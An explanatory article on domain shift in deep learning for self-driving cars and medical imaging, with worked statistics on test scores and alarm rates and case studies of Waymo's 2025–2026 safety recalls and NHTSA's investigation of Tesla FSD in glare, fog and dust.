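# Knowing in advance when deep learning will fail in self-driving cars and medicine

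## What domain shift is and why it is most dangerous in driving and medicine

Deep learning makes software from examples rather than hand-written rules. Engineers adjust a large mathematical function, called a deep neural network, until its outputs match the known answers for a large collection of inputs. Driverless cars use these networks to find pedestrians in camera images, and hospitals use them to find tumors in scans. Domain shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a network and the data it receives in use, such as images taken at night instead of during the day, or scans from a different make of scanner. The network still produces answers in the usual form, but more of them may be wrong.

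Both sectors now use these systems on a large scale. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* puts the fleet that October at roughly 4,000 cars and cites a Semafor report that the company wants five times as many by the end of 2027. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration's registry of AI-enabled devices held 1,430 authorizations at the end of 2025. The list goes back to 1995, so not all of them use deep learning.

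### What a test score measures

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the usual way to train and test a network. Developers collect images with known answers and split them into training, validation and test sets. An algorithm compares the network's output for each training image with the correct answer and repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers (often tens of millions) that determine its output, to reduce the error. Developers use the validation set to watch for overfitting, which is when the network starts to match accidental features of the training images. They use the test set only after training, to estimate how well the network does on images it has never processed.

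Training a neural network f means adjusting it to make its average loss, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), as small as possible, where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its correct answer and L measures how far the network's output is from that answer. If the test examples come from the same distribution P(x, y) as the training examples, the average loss on the test set is a fair estimate of the loss on further examples from P. Hospitals and roads supply examples from some other distribution, P*, which appears nowhere in the calculation. Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that developers almost always draw the test set at random from the same pool as the training data. A good test score therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on data from elsewhere. The direct remedy is external validation, which means testing the finished model on data from places that supplied none of its training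 data.

A recent competition shows how large the gap can be. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on RARE25, in which teams built networks to spot early cancerous growth in images of the esophagus. The patients had Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining that raises the risk of cancer. The training images came from two Dutch hospitals, and the organizers' hidden images came from twelve. A team from the University of Tokyo measured its network by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network averaged 0.946 on held-back parts of the training data but reached only 0.771 on a separate development set. All the images came from the same model of endoscope, so a new device did not cause the drop. The team attributed it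 to differences in hospitals and imaging conditions. Anonymization had also left compression marks on some training images, while the test images had none.

Test scores have other weaknesses. Castro and colleagues warn that developers who repeatedly reuse a test set while improving a network gradually fit their choices to it, which inflates the score. A network can also score well by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Standard training counts every error equally, whereas safety engineers multiply how often a situation occurs by how bad the outcome would be. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) describe this mismatch in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*.

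Because the overall error rate counts every test example equally, training tends to produce a network that does well on common cases and worse on rare ones. The rate can therefore be a poor guide to how often the network will fail in places where those rare cases are common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that night scenes make up 1% of a test set, and that the network errs on 20% of them and on 1% of everything else. Its overall error rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.2%. In a taxi that does half its driving at night, the same network would have an error rate of 10.5%.

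### Four ways the data can change

"Dataset shift" and "distribution shift" usually mean the same as "domain shift", though some machine-learning authors use "domain shift" only for a change of scanner or camera.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but a pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian. Castro and colleagues give a medical example, a network trained mostly on scans of older patients, whose brains differ in size and appearance from those of younger patients.

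What a system looks for can also become more or less common while each case looks the same as before (P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not). Doctors call this prevalence shift. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US scientific advisory body, describes imaging systems trained at a university hospital and then used at one with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. Cases that were rare in training may be routine there. On the road, electric scooters went from absent to common. Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch note that many datasets contain no scooter riders and that a network would generally label them pedestrians. Scooter riders move much faster than pedestrians, so the wrong label could cause the car to mispredict where a rider will be in two seconds.

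In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes, so the same input x now has a different correct answer y. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict death from COVID-19 before vaccines existed, which would dangerously overestimate the risk once most patients had been vaccinated. Concept shift also occurs when a car designed for American roads is shipped to Britain. Hodge and colleagues list this case under changed inputs, since vehicles, weather and road layout all differ, but the right answer changes too, because the car should now keep to the left lane on an empty two-lane road.

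Finally, domain shift can occur when the instrument changes, even if what it measures does not. Car cameras blur, sensors age, and mountings degrade and vibrate. In medicine, developers may train a network on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla research machine, and doctors may then use it on scans from an ordinary 1.5-tesla one. Formally this is another change of inputs, but it is useful to treat it separately because a hospital can cause it by buying a scanner, even if its patients stay the same.

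These shifts can have similar symptoms, but it matters in practice which one has happened. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, point out that a new scanner can move a network's outputs much as a real rise in disease would. If the disease has become more common, a light recalibration of the outputs is often enough. If the scanner is the cause, the same correction may make the results much worse. Monitoring only the outputs can also miss the change entirely. On samples of 250 examinations from a set of American mammograms taken on six scanners, a check of the outputs detected only 25% of simulated scanner changes, while nearly all the checks that compared the images themselves detected at least 80%.

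Domain shift can also occur when a system stays in one place. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes "setting drift", when a model is moved to a new place, from "temporal drift", when patients, workflows or testing protocols change where the model is already used. An external validation from three years ago covers only setting drift, at best.

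### How often an alarm is right

A change in frequency can spoil a system even when the network performs exactly as well as before. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it correctly leaves alone. A doctor looking at an alarm needs a third figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are right. If p is the share of patients who are ill, then

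positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

An example is a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity that is run on two groups of 10,000 people. In the first group, one in ten people is ill, and in the second, one in a hundred is.

| | 10% ill | 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms (90% of the ill) | 900 | 90 |
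| Healthy patients | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms (10% of the healthy) | 900 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | about 8% |

Half the alarms are correct in the first clinic, but only one in twelve is correct in the second. The second clinic could raise the threshold for an alarm, but the system would then miss more ill patients.

RARE25 produced this effect with real images. The winning network, from the German Cancer Research Center, had an AUC of 0.920 on the full test set, in which about 12% of images showed disease. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the diseased images, 32% of the images it flagged were diseased. Jaspers and colleagues then resampled the test set to one diseased image per hundred healthy ones, which is closer to routine surveillance, and that share fell to 3.5%. No team got above 4%. The AUC does not reflect this drop, because it compares diseased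 and healthy images in pairs and takes no account of how many healthy ones there are. The published counts imply that the winner's specificity at that threshold was roughly 73%, so it flagged about 27% of healthy images, and at a hundred to one these false alarms far outnumber the correct ones.

The same arithmetic applies to a car that brakes for obstacles, since far fewer than one camera image in a hundred shows a real emergency. Needless braking is itself dangerous, and the car industry's functional-safety standard puts some kinds of it in its strictest class.

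### Stated limits, failure conditions and silent failures

Makers deal with domain shift partly by saying where their product should be used. In driving, the operational design domain is the set of stated conditions (roads, speeds, weather, times) in which an automated driving system is meant to work. Within that domain, the system does all the driving without a human supervising from the driver's seat. Driver assistance also steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and take over when needed. In medicine, the counterpart to the operational design domain is the intended use, which states the patients, setting, equipment and purpose for which a regulator approves a device.

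A failure condition is a describable circumstance, such as a place, a device, a patient group, a kind of weather or an event, in which a system's error rate rises above what is acceptable. Some failure conditions lie outside the system's stated limits, but the dangerous ones often lie inside them. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain, so it would be unsurprising if the detector misread it. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the network may never learn it if it appears in only a handful of training images. The network may also fail to learn another European sign because the training settings that gave the best overall score worked poorly for that sign.

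Describing the limits more carefully helps only up to a point. Abrecht and colleagues observe that a description can list weather, lighting and road users, but the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. "Light rain" covers many different images, and the network may handle most of them but fail on some.

Failure conditions are hard to discover in use when the system fails silently, giving a wrong output with normal confidence and no warning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that safety checks built on trained systems "may fail silently and unpredictably" when real data differ enough from the training data. They had seen speech recognizers trained on clean recordings make confident mistakes on noisy ones, and they imagined a classifier so sure of a wrong diagnosis that no human would look at the case. Today's networks are much more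 capable than those of 2016, but they still have this problem.

### Why driving and medicine are the standard examples

Domain shift affects many kinds of software, but in driving and medicine the resulting mistakes often can't be undone. If a voice assistant misunderstands an accent, the user wastes a minute and tries again. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, trying again can't reverse the harm. In Barrett's esophagus, missing an early growth in an image can mean the disease is advanced by the time it is treated. Doctors can treat early growths through an endoscope with high rates of success, while survival in advanced disease is far worse.

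The number of decisions makes this harder. Lohn calculated that a component processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to make no more than one error in a thousand hours. That somewhat overstates the difficulty, because a well-designed car can combine several sensors and many successive images to be more reliable than any one component. But this redundancy works only if the parts fail independently, and fog or darkness may degrade several of them at once.

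Self-driving cars and medical systems also work in conditions that their operators cannot fully control. A warehouse owner can keep the lighting constant and strangers out, so robots there have a fairly predictable environment. A taxi company can decline to drive in snow but cannot control what is lying in the road, and a hospital cannot choose which diseases its patients have. The National Academies call such settings open worlds, meaning that new kinds of object, vehicle or disease will turn up even while the system stays within its stated limits.

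Using the same model in many places adds to the danger because every copy has the same weaknesses. Human drivers differ from one another, which gives some protection against all of them failing in the same way on the same day. A fleet running one version of one program has no such protection, and neither do forty hospitals that have bought the same model. Lohn, who makes the point about human variety, adds that uniformity also has an advantage, since nobody could afford to test every driver in depth but a company can do that with a single program. This is also a reason to expect more of makers, because a test of any copy could find a weakness that all copies share.

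Human supervision is a limited safeguard against these failures. An automated driving system has no human supervising it from the driver's seat, and a driverless taxi has no driver at all. Driver assistance has a human supervisor, but people become less available to step in as the system does more of the work. Doctors do look at the scans themselves. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* urges them to report cases where they disagree with the software, but questions whether they are ready to notice when such systems fail. People searching images miss rare targets disproportionately often, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect, so human checking is weakest for the same cases that were scarce in the training data. Staff in a clinic where eleven alarms in twelve are false also learn to ignore alarms.

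Failures seem harder to notice in medicine than in driving, where a collision is immediately obvious. Scans in routine use come without a correct answer to check the software against, which is why Castro and colleagues consider performance after deployment difficult or even impossible to assess. A tumor that the software missed may be found a year later, and by then nobody may connect it with the software.

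### Three kinds of knowledge

Someone asking whether a system is safe may want to know any of three facts, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

Failures are rare on average, but that average holds only for a particular mix of conditions. The imaginary network above had an overall error rate of 1.2%, which was accurate but useless for judging the risk of driving at night.

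Another question is which conditions cause the failures. The answer is a list of conditions, ideally with an error rate for each. Checking a condition can take few images. If the error rate at night is 20%, a hundred night images with known answers will usually give a figure between 12% and 28%, which is plainly different from 1%. But somebody first has to think of testing at night. Checking is also harder when the condition is rare or dangerous to stage, or when it raises the error rate only a little.

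The last is that the current input is one the system is likely to get wrong. Researchers try to identify such inputs with out-of-distribution detection, which flags individual inputs that are unlike the training data. A list of failure conditions isn't enough for this. The maker of a car meant for freeways in good weather may know that fog is a problem, but the car still has to recognize fog, and if it uses another trained network to do so, that network will also make mistakes. The National Academies also found that the validity of these detectors depends on assumptions nobody can check before deployment, chiefly that the unusual inputs engineers collected for testing resemble the ones the system will encounter later.

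Lohn notes that detecting an unfamiliar input does little to predict how the model will behave on it. Some unfamiliar inputs are harmless, and in his experiments accuracy fell gradually as inputs moved away from the training data.

Amodei and colleagues wanted a system in a new environment to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. The first is close to a measure of average performance, and the second is close to a live warning. They did not ask for a list of the conditions in which the system will fail, which a hospital needs before it buys a model and a city needs before it admits a fleet of self-driving cars. A live warning comes only once the system is in use, and its value depends on what can be done in the time left. A doubtful scan can wait for a radiologist. A car can slow down and give an unknown object more room if the warning comes early enough.

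## Waymo's robotaxis at closed freeway lanes, floods and school buses

Waymo's safety recalls publicly document conditions in which its driverless taxis have failed. In a safety recall, a manufacturer formally reports a vehicle defect and repairs it, sometimes with a software update. In the United States, the manufacturer files the report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, so many of the details below are Waymo's own account. The filings give exact dates and vehicle counts but explain little. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect empty in its filings on school buses, floods and the freeway events of spring 2026.

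Waymo owns all the affected cars, so customers don't have to bring them in for repair. The company sends the cars new software or changes the rules on where and when they may drive. Waymo had issued six recalls by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, and it filed two more that November. The table starts with the recall that followed collisions with gates and chains (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025).

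| Filed | Vehicles | Defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates and chains | Newer software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moving off while a school bus still had its stop arm out | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | Software update and operational changes |
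| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering and staying in closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving for now; final remedy in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Mishandling manual traffic control at intersections | Software update |

The vehicle counts mostly reflect the fleet's size at the time. Waymo reported the defect in 100% of the affected vehicles in each of the four filings up to June 2026.

### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

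Waymo added freeway driving in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The first events in the recall filings came in April 2026. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone on April 11, and the same thing happened five more times on April 19. Waymo said a company safety committee met on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of freeway closures and responded to them.

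On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones from the open lane into the closed lanes beside it. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Waymo stressed that the restriction was voluntary and that it had notified the regulators itself.

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on June 8, and the company reported it to NHTSA on June 12, according to the agency's acknowledgment letter. Early press coverage described the fix as still in development. According to the report as amended on July 2, Waymo began introducing new software on June 16, began a gradual return to freeways on June 25, and had the software in every driverless car by June 29. Waymo designed the update to recognize construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. The company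 also improved its information on planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had driven into a zone.

According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's November filing lists eight new cases of its robotaxis entering closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The last three appear to be the ones described in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, in which cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

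A day later, a Waymo car tried to overtake police during a traffic break. In this maneuver, California Highway Patrol officers switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the freeway lanes to hold back traffic, which clears the road ahead for workers or a tow truck. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past, but the police blocked it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from driving or testing on the state's freeways, effective November 11. A DMV spokesperson called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for those of May 18. Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide on Wednesday, November 18, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, which covers both the freeway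 recall and the second November recall.

Waymo filed the November recalls on Thursday the 19th and announced them on Friday the 20th, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), so reports give either date. Reports also disagree about the number of cars. The November filing covers 4,488 cars with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway* mentions a report that gave 3,871, which was the June figure and covered only fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

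As of November 30, Waymo had no permanent fix, and its cars were still off the freeways. California will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the fall closed-lane events. Its June filing doesn't mention collisions, though InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into* notes that nobody had reported injuries or deaths. Eleven entries into closed lanes without a collision can't rule out a collision risk of nearly 24% per entry, because at a 24% risk, eleven in a row would still end without a collision about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The Next Web reports that one passenger expected to die during one of the entries and that Waymo offered three free rides.

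### Did the cars misread the closures or ignore them?

A driving system has to identify what is around the car, predict what other road users will do and choose how to drive. The freeway failures could have come from any of these steps. For Phoenix, Waymo wrote that the cars did not recognize the ramp-closure signs, which is a failure at the first step. For the Bay Area, it wrote that the system wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". That wording leaves open whether the cars failed to detect the closure or detected it and drove in anyway.

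The answer determines which test would have found the fault. If the cars could not recognize closures, engineers could have found this by running the system on recordings of many closures and counting how many it missed. If the priorities were wrong, the system might have scored perfectly on the same test, because the fault would appear only when a closure and another hazard were present together. Testing ten kinds of closure with each of ten kinds of hazard takes a hundred tests instead of ten, even before varying the light, speed or traffic.

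Domain shift is a plausible cause, though the June filing does not establish it. Waymo had only recently extended its operational design domain to freeways, where a closure looks different from roadworks on a city street and leaves less time to react. Showing that domain shift was the cause would take evidence that closures like these were scarce in the training data, and that the system recognized them less often than the kinds of closures it was trained on. Waymo published neither, and did not specify in the filing which parts of the system are trained networks. If the priorities were at fault, domain shift may not have been involved.

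Freeway lane closures were easy to foresee. Any list of what a car will meet on a freeway would include construction, and the Phoenix closures were planned before the cars arrived. Waymo could also have afforded to test for them by laying out cones and signs on a closed track. Gizmodo reported in June that the company had recently acquired a 5,500-acre proving ground.

A car that wrongly enters 1% of the closures it meets has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 different ones without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a clean run of 300 would be fair evidence that the failure rate was below 1%. Even a 1% rate might be too high for a fleet of thousands, because if the cars met 1,000 closures a week, they would wrongly enter ten of them. Waymo would therefore need thousands of varied tests, most of them in simulation. Getting the right variety is hard because test engineers build the kinds of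 closures they expect, while real road crews run short of cones, park trucks in odd places and leave signs up after the work has ended.

Waymo may have done a good deal of this. Its filing describes what the June software changed but not how the company tested it, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo ran too few tests or the wrong kind. They can see that each fix came after one form of the problem and that another form followed. After Phoenix, Waymo took measures to address cars driving past ramp signs into planned closures, but in May cars drove between cones from the next lane. The June software addressed both, but in the fall cars entered closed lanes again.

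One possible reason is that the June fix was based on 13 events in two metropolitan areas. Engineers who adjust a system until it handles 13 known cases learn little about how it will handle the next one, for the same reason that a test set becomes less useful when developers keep reusing it. Better information on planned closures wouldn't help when police close a lane after a crash. A later software release could also have weakened the fix. Waymo has not published an explanation.

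The traffic break is harder to judge. Hogan argues that driving is partly a social activity, in which people improvise rules and others follow them, and that no list of what-ifs covers every case. He had never heard of a traffic break before he moved to California, but when he encountered one, he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A system developed partly in Arizona could plausibly have encountered few of them. That would be a domain shift, though nobody has shown that it happened. Still, a traffic break is a standard police maneuver. Officers could have described it to Waymo in an afternoon, and Waymo could have staged one with a few cars on its own track.

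The other November recall, which did follow a collision, concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. That suggests the system recognized the signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight, although the published accounts don't make this clear. Testing for this fault requires only a person giving hand signals and a truck driving past. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, two weeks before it announced the recall.

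### Many cars making the same error

Of the 13 freeway events in the June filing, 12 happened on two days. Independent errors would almost never cluster this closely. Over the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, events averaged about one every three days. Even at an average of one a day, independent errors would produce a day with seven or more events only about once in 33 years.

The likely explanation is that the cars were all running the same software and met the same closure, or closures that looked alike. The 13 events may have involved only a handful of different closures, so they are weaker evidence about closures in general than 13 unrelated events would be. Similarly, if 500 cars pass one well-marked closure without trouble, Waymo has learned about only one closure. A failure rate per mile also gives a misleading picture of the danger, because it suggests that errors are infrequent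 and evenly spread, when several cars could drive into one construction crew's work zone in a single night.

A fleet has an advantage over individual human drivers because a company that notices one car wrongly entering a work zone can send all its other cars around the closure within minutes. Waymo's filing doesn't give the times of the seven entries on May 18 or the number of closures involved, so we can't tell whether a faster response would have prevented some of them. The first entry is hard to notice when the car doesn't report an error, because the company may hear about it only from a passenger, the police or a later review of recordings.

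### Floodwater and a smaller operational design domain

On April 20, 2026, the day Waymo's committee began reviewing the Phoenix closures, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". According to Waymo, the defect is that its cars may slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. Waymo warned that a car that enters such water can lose control, but did not mention whether this one hit anything.

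The fault was mainly in how the system decided to respond to the water. It had detected the water, so a test that measured only detection would have counted the encounter as a success. The decision is difficult because stopping on a 40 mph road risks a collision from behind, and a puddle can look much like a flood from a few yards away. Waymo's phrase "potentially untraversable" suggests that the system had registered a possible danger without establishing how deep the water was. Slowing down was a compromise that worked for puddles but not for floods.

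Waymo had foreseen flooding, since its system had a way to detect floodwater. It could have tested the response by flooding a section of track to several depths and driving cars toward the water at different speeds. Adding deep water to a simulated 40 mph road would be cheaper still. The fault appears to depend on the type of road, since Waymo limits the recall to higher-speed roadways, so flood tests only on slow city streets could have missed it. As with the freeways, nothing in the filing shows that the training data lacked floods, and a car that detects water and drives on is poor evidence for domain shift.

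Waymo's first remedy changed the operational design domain but not the driving software. On the day of the event, it began keeping cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, using weather-related controls and map changes. Four days later, the safety board decided on a recall. In its letter about the recall, NHTSA told Waymo to send an amended report once it could describe the final remedy.

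Narrowing the domain is quick, and it works even when engineers don't yet understand the fault. Waymo did it within a day, while its freeway software update in June took about a month. But narrowing the domain shrinks the service. It also doesn't make the system any better at handling floods, so safety now depends on keeping the cars away from them.

To do that, Waymo needs to know where floods will be before its cars get there, but it has only a forecast. Most roads with a raised risk of flooding on a given day will stay passable, so the rule cancels many trips that would have been safe. It also doesn't cover floods from a burst water main on a dry day. So the cars still need to detect water, and the question of what they should do after detecting it is still unsolved.

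A company can narrow the domain more finely when it can learn about hazards from sources outside the car. Weather services forecast heavy rain and highway agencies schedule most construction, so Waymo could try to exclude flood-prone roads and planned closures while keeping the rest of its service. It had no schedule for traffic breaks or emergency closures. After the June fix failed, Waymo could reliably keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes only by keeping them off freeways altogether. Rivers compares the two remedies and notes that Waymo treats the freeway restriction as temporary, until it is confident about how its cars handle closures.

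### School buses and the software release of August 2025

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop or slow for these buses and then drive on too early. When NHTSA opened an investigation that October, it described a car that stopped, then steered around the front of a bus, passed close to students getting off, and drove down the other side past the stop arm. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes. In one, according to the district's letter cited in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

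Waymo explained the mechanism in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in more detail than in its other filings. The system has a feature that keeps the car from blocking certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem, until a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The system could then class its own car, while waiting for a school bus, as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the feature made the car drive on to get out of the way.

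So the cars saw the buses but went wrong in predicting and deciding, because of how the new prediction method combined with the old feature for getting out of a bus's way. Each part may have been fine by itself. The new method may well have been more accurate on average, and getting out of a bus's way is usually correct. Engineers who tested the predictions alone, or the old feature with the old predictions, could have found nothing wrong.

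Only the software had changed between May and September. The buses, streets and children were the same, and nothing in the filing suggests that domain shift in the ordinary sense was to blame. The update arguably created a domain shift inside the car, because the old feature began to receive predictions of a kind its designers had not tested it with, but that is an interpretation and not a finding of Waymo's. A change to one part of a system can invalidate earlier test results for other parts, so engineers need to repeat those tests after each release, including tests of behavior that nobody meant to change.

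Such a test would have taken little effort. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, so the company must have had recordings of many stopped school buses. It could have run the new software on those recordings and checked whether the car stayed stopped until the bus retracted its stop arm. Recorded road users can't react when the new software does something different, but this known weakness of replay would hardly matter here, because the bus is standing still and the car's first wrong movement already counts as a failure. The filing doesn't describe the tests before the August release, so Waymo may have run such a test with too few buses, or with buses in the wrong positions.

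Ordinary test driving would have been a poor way to find the fault. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behavior between September 25 and November 14, when its system was driving roughly two million miles a week. That is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. The fault was more common than this, since many early departures surely went without a citation, but a test fleet covering 50,000 miles could easily have missed it. A fleet driving in July and August would also have encountered few school buses.

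Waymo's monitoring caught the problem fairly soon. The company deployed the release widely in mid-September and dates the first known event to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On October 30 the safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and 17. Waymo reported that the behavior caused no collisions and that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working throughout. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, acknowledged that the cars' behavior "should be better".

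Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, but the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, because Waymo installed the update in stages. On November 9, 2026, however, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update. NHTSA has not yet determined why they happened.

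The wording of the recall suggests one explanation. Waymo defined the defect as the car moving off to avoid blocking another vehicle, and it may have fixed that completely. But a car can pass a stopped school bus for other reasons, such as a parked truck hiding the stop arm or the system mistaking the bus for one that has broken down. Parents and police care that the car passed the bus, whatever the reason. A later release may also have brought the old fault back.

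Waymo's comparison with human drivers also doesn't show whether its cars will stop for a particular school bus. Before it decided on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, and Waymo's cars may well do so less often on average. The school district wanted to know whether the cars would stop for its buses, and it asked Waymo to stay away from schools during pick-up and drop-off until the company could guarantee that they would. This would have narrowed the operational design domain with unusual precision, because schools publish their hours. Waymo's recall filing lists only software changes.

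Waymo could test its next fix by checking whether the car drives past a school bus's extended stop arm, rather than checking for a particular cause. The car would fail if it did so for any reason, and engineers would run the test on every recorded school bus before each release. They would need to anticipate encounters with school buses, but not what might cause the car to fail.

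## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Cameras lose detail in direct sun, fog or dust. Tesla knew this by 2021, when it built a feature to warn drivers that their car's cameras had become unreliable. US regulators are investigating whether the cars detect the problem early enough for the driver to respond.

The product is called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite the name it is driver assistance, so the driver has to supervise it.

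### Driving with cameras alone

Tesla used to combine cameras with a forward radar. In May 2021 it announced that it would drop the radar from its Model 3 and Model Y, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the electric-car site Electrek. FSD now detects the road ahead with cameras only. With the change, Tesla introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver.

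Radar works in sunlight, fog and dust, but its picture of the world is coarse. It can have trouble telling a stopped car from a metal sign above the road, which leads to needless braking. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued publicly for years that conflicting readings from different sensors create ambiguity that is riskier than relying on one kind of sensor. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article labeled as AI-generated, summarizes this argument and adds that Tesla fitted its own high-precision radar to some cars, then dropped it on the grounds that it added more noise than useful signal.

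The argument has some merit in clear weather, but in fog a disagreement between sensors is useful information. If the radar registers an object 80 meters ahead and the cameras register nothing, one of them is wrong, which is a reason for the car to slow down. A car with only cameras has to detect that its view is poor from the same poor images. Musk reportedly conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no available radar was good enough.

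Tesla also relies on the amount of driving data its fleet collects. More training images can help a network make out a faint shape in fog, but not one that is missing from the image because the sun has saturated the camera's sensor.

### What the investigators found

NHTSA opened the inquiry on October 17, 2024. Its notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million vehicles at the time.

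On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA's upgrade notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. The agency also planned to analyze six more recent incidents. In 2024 it had described the possible defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, and in 2026 it narrowed this to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

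In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect conditions that impaired the cameras, which the agency called common, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency also learned from Tesla's answers of more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

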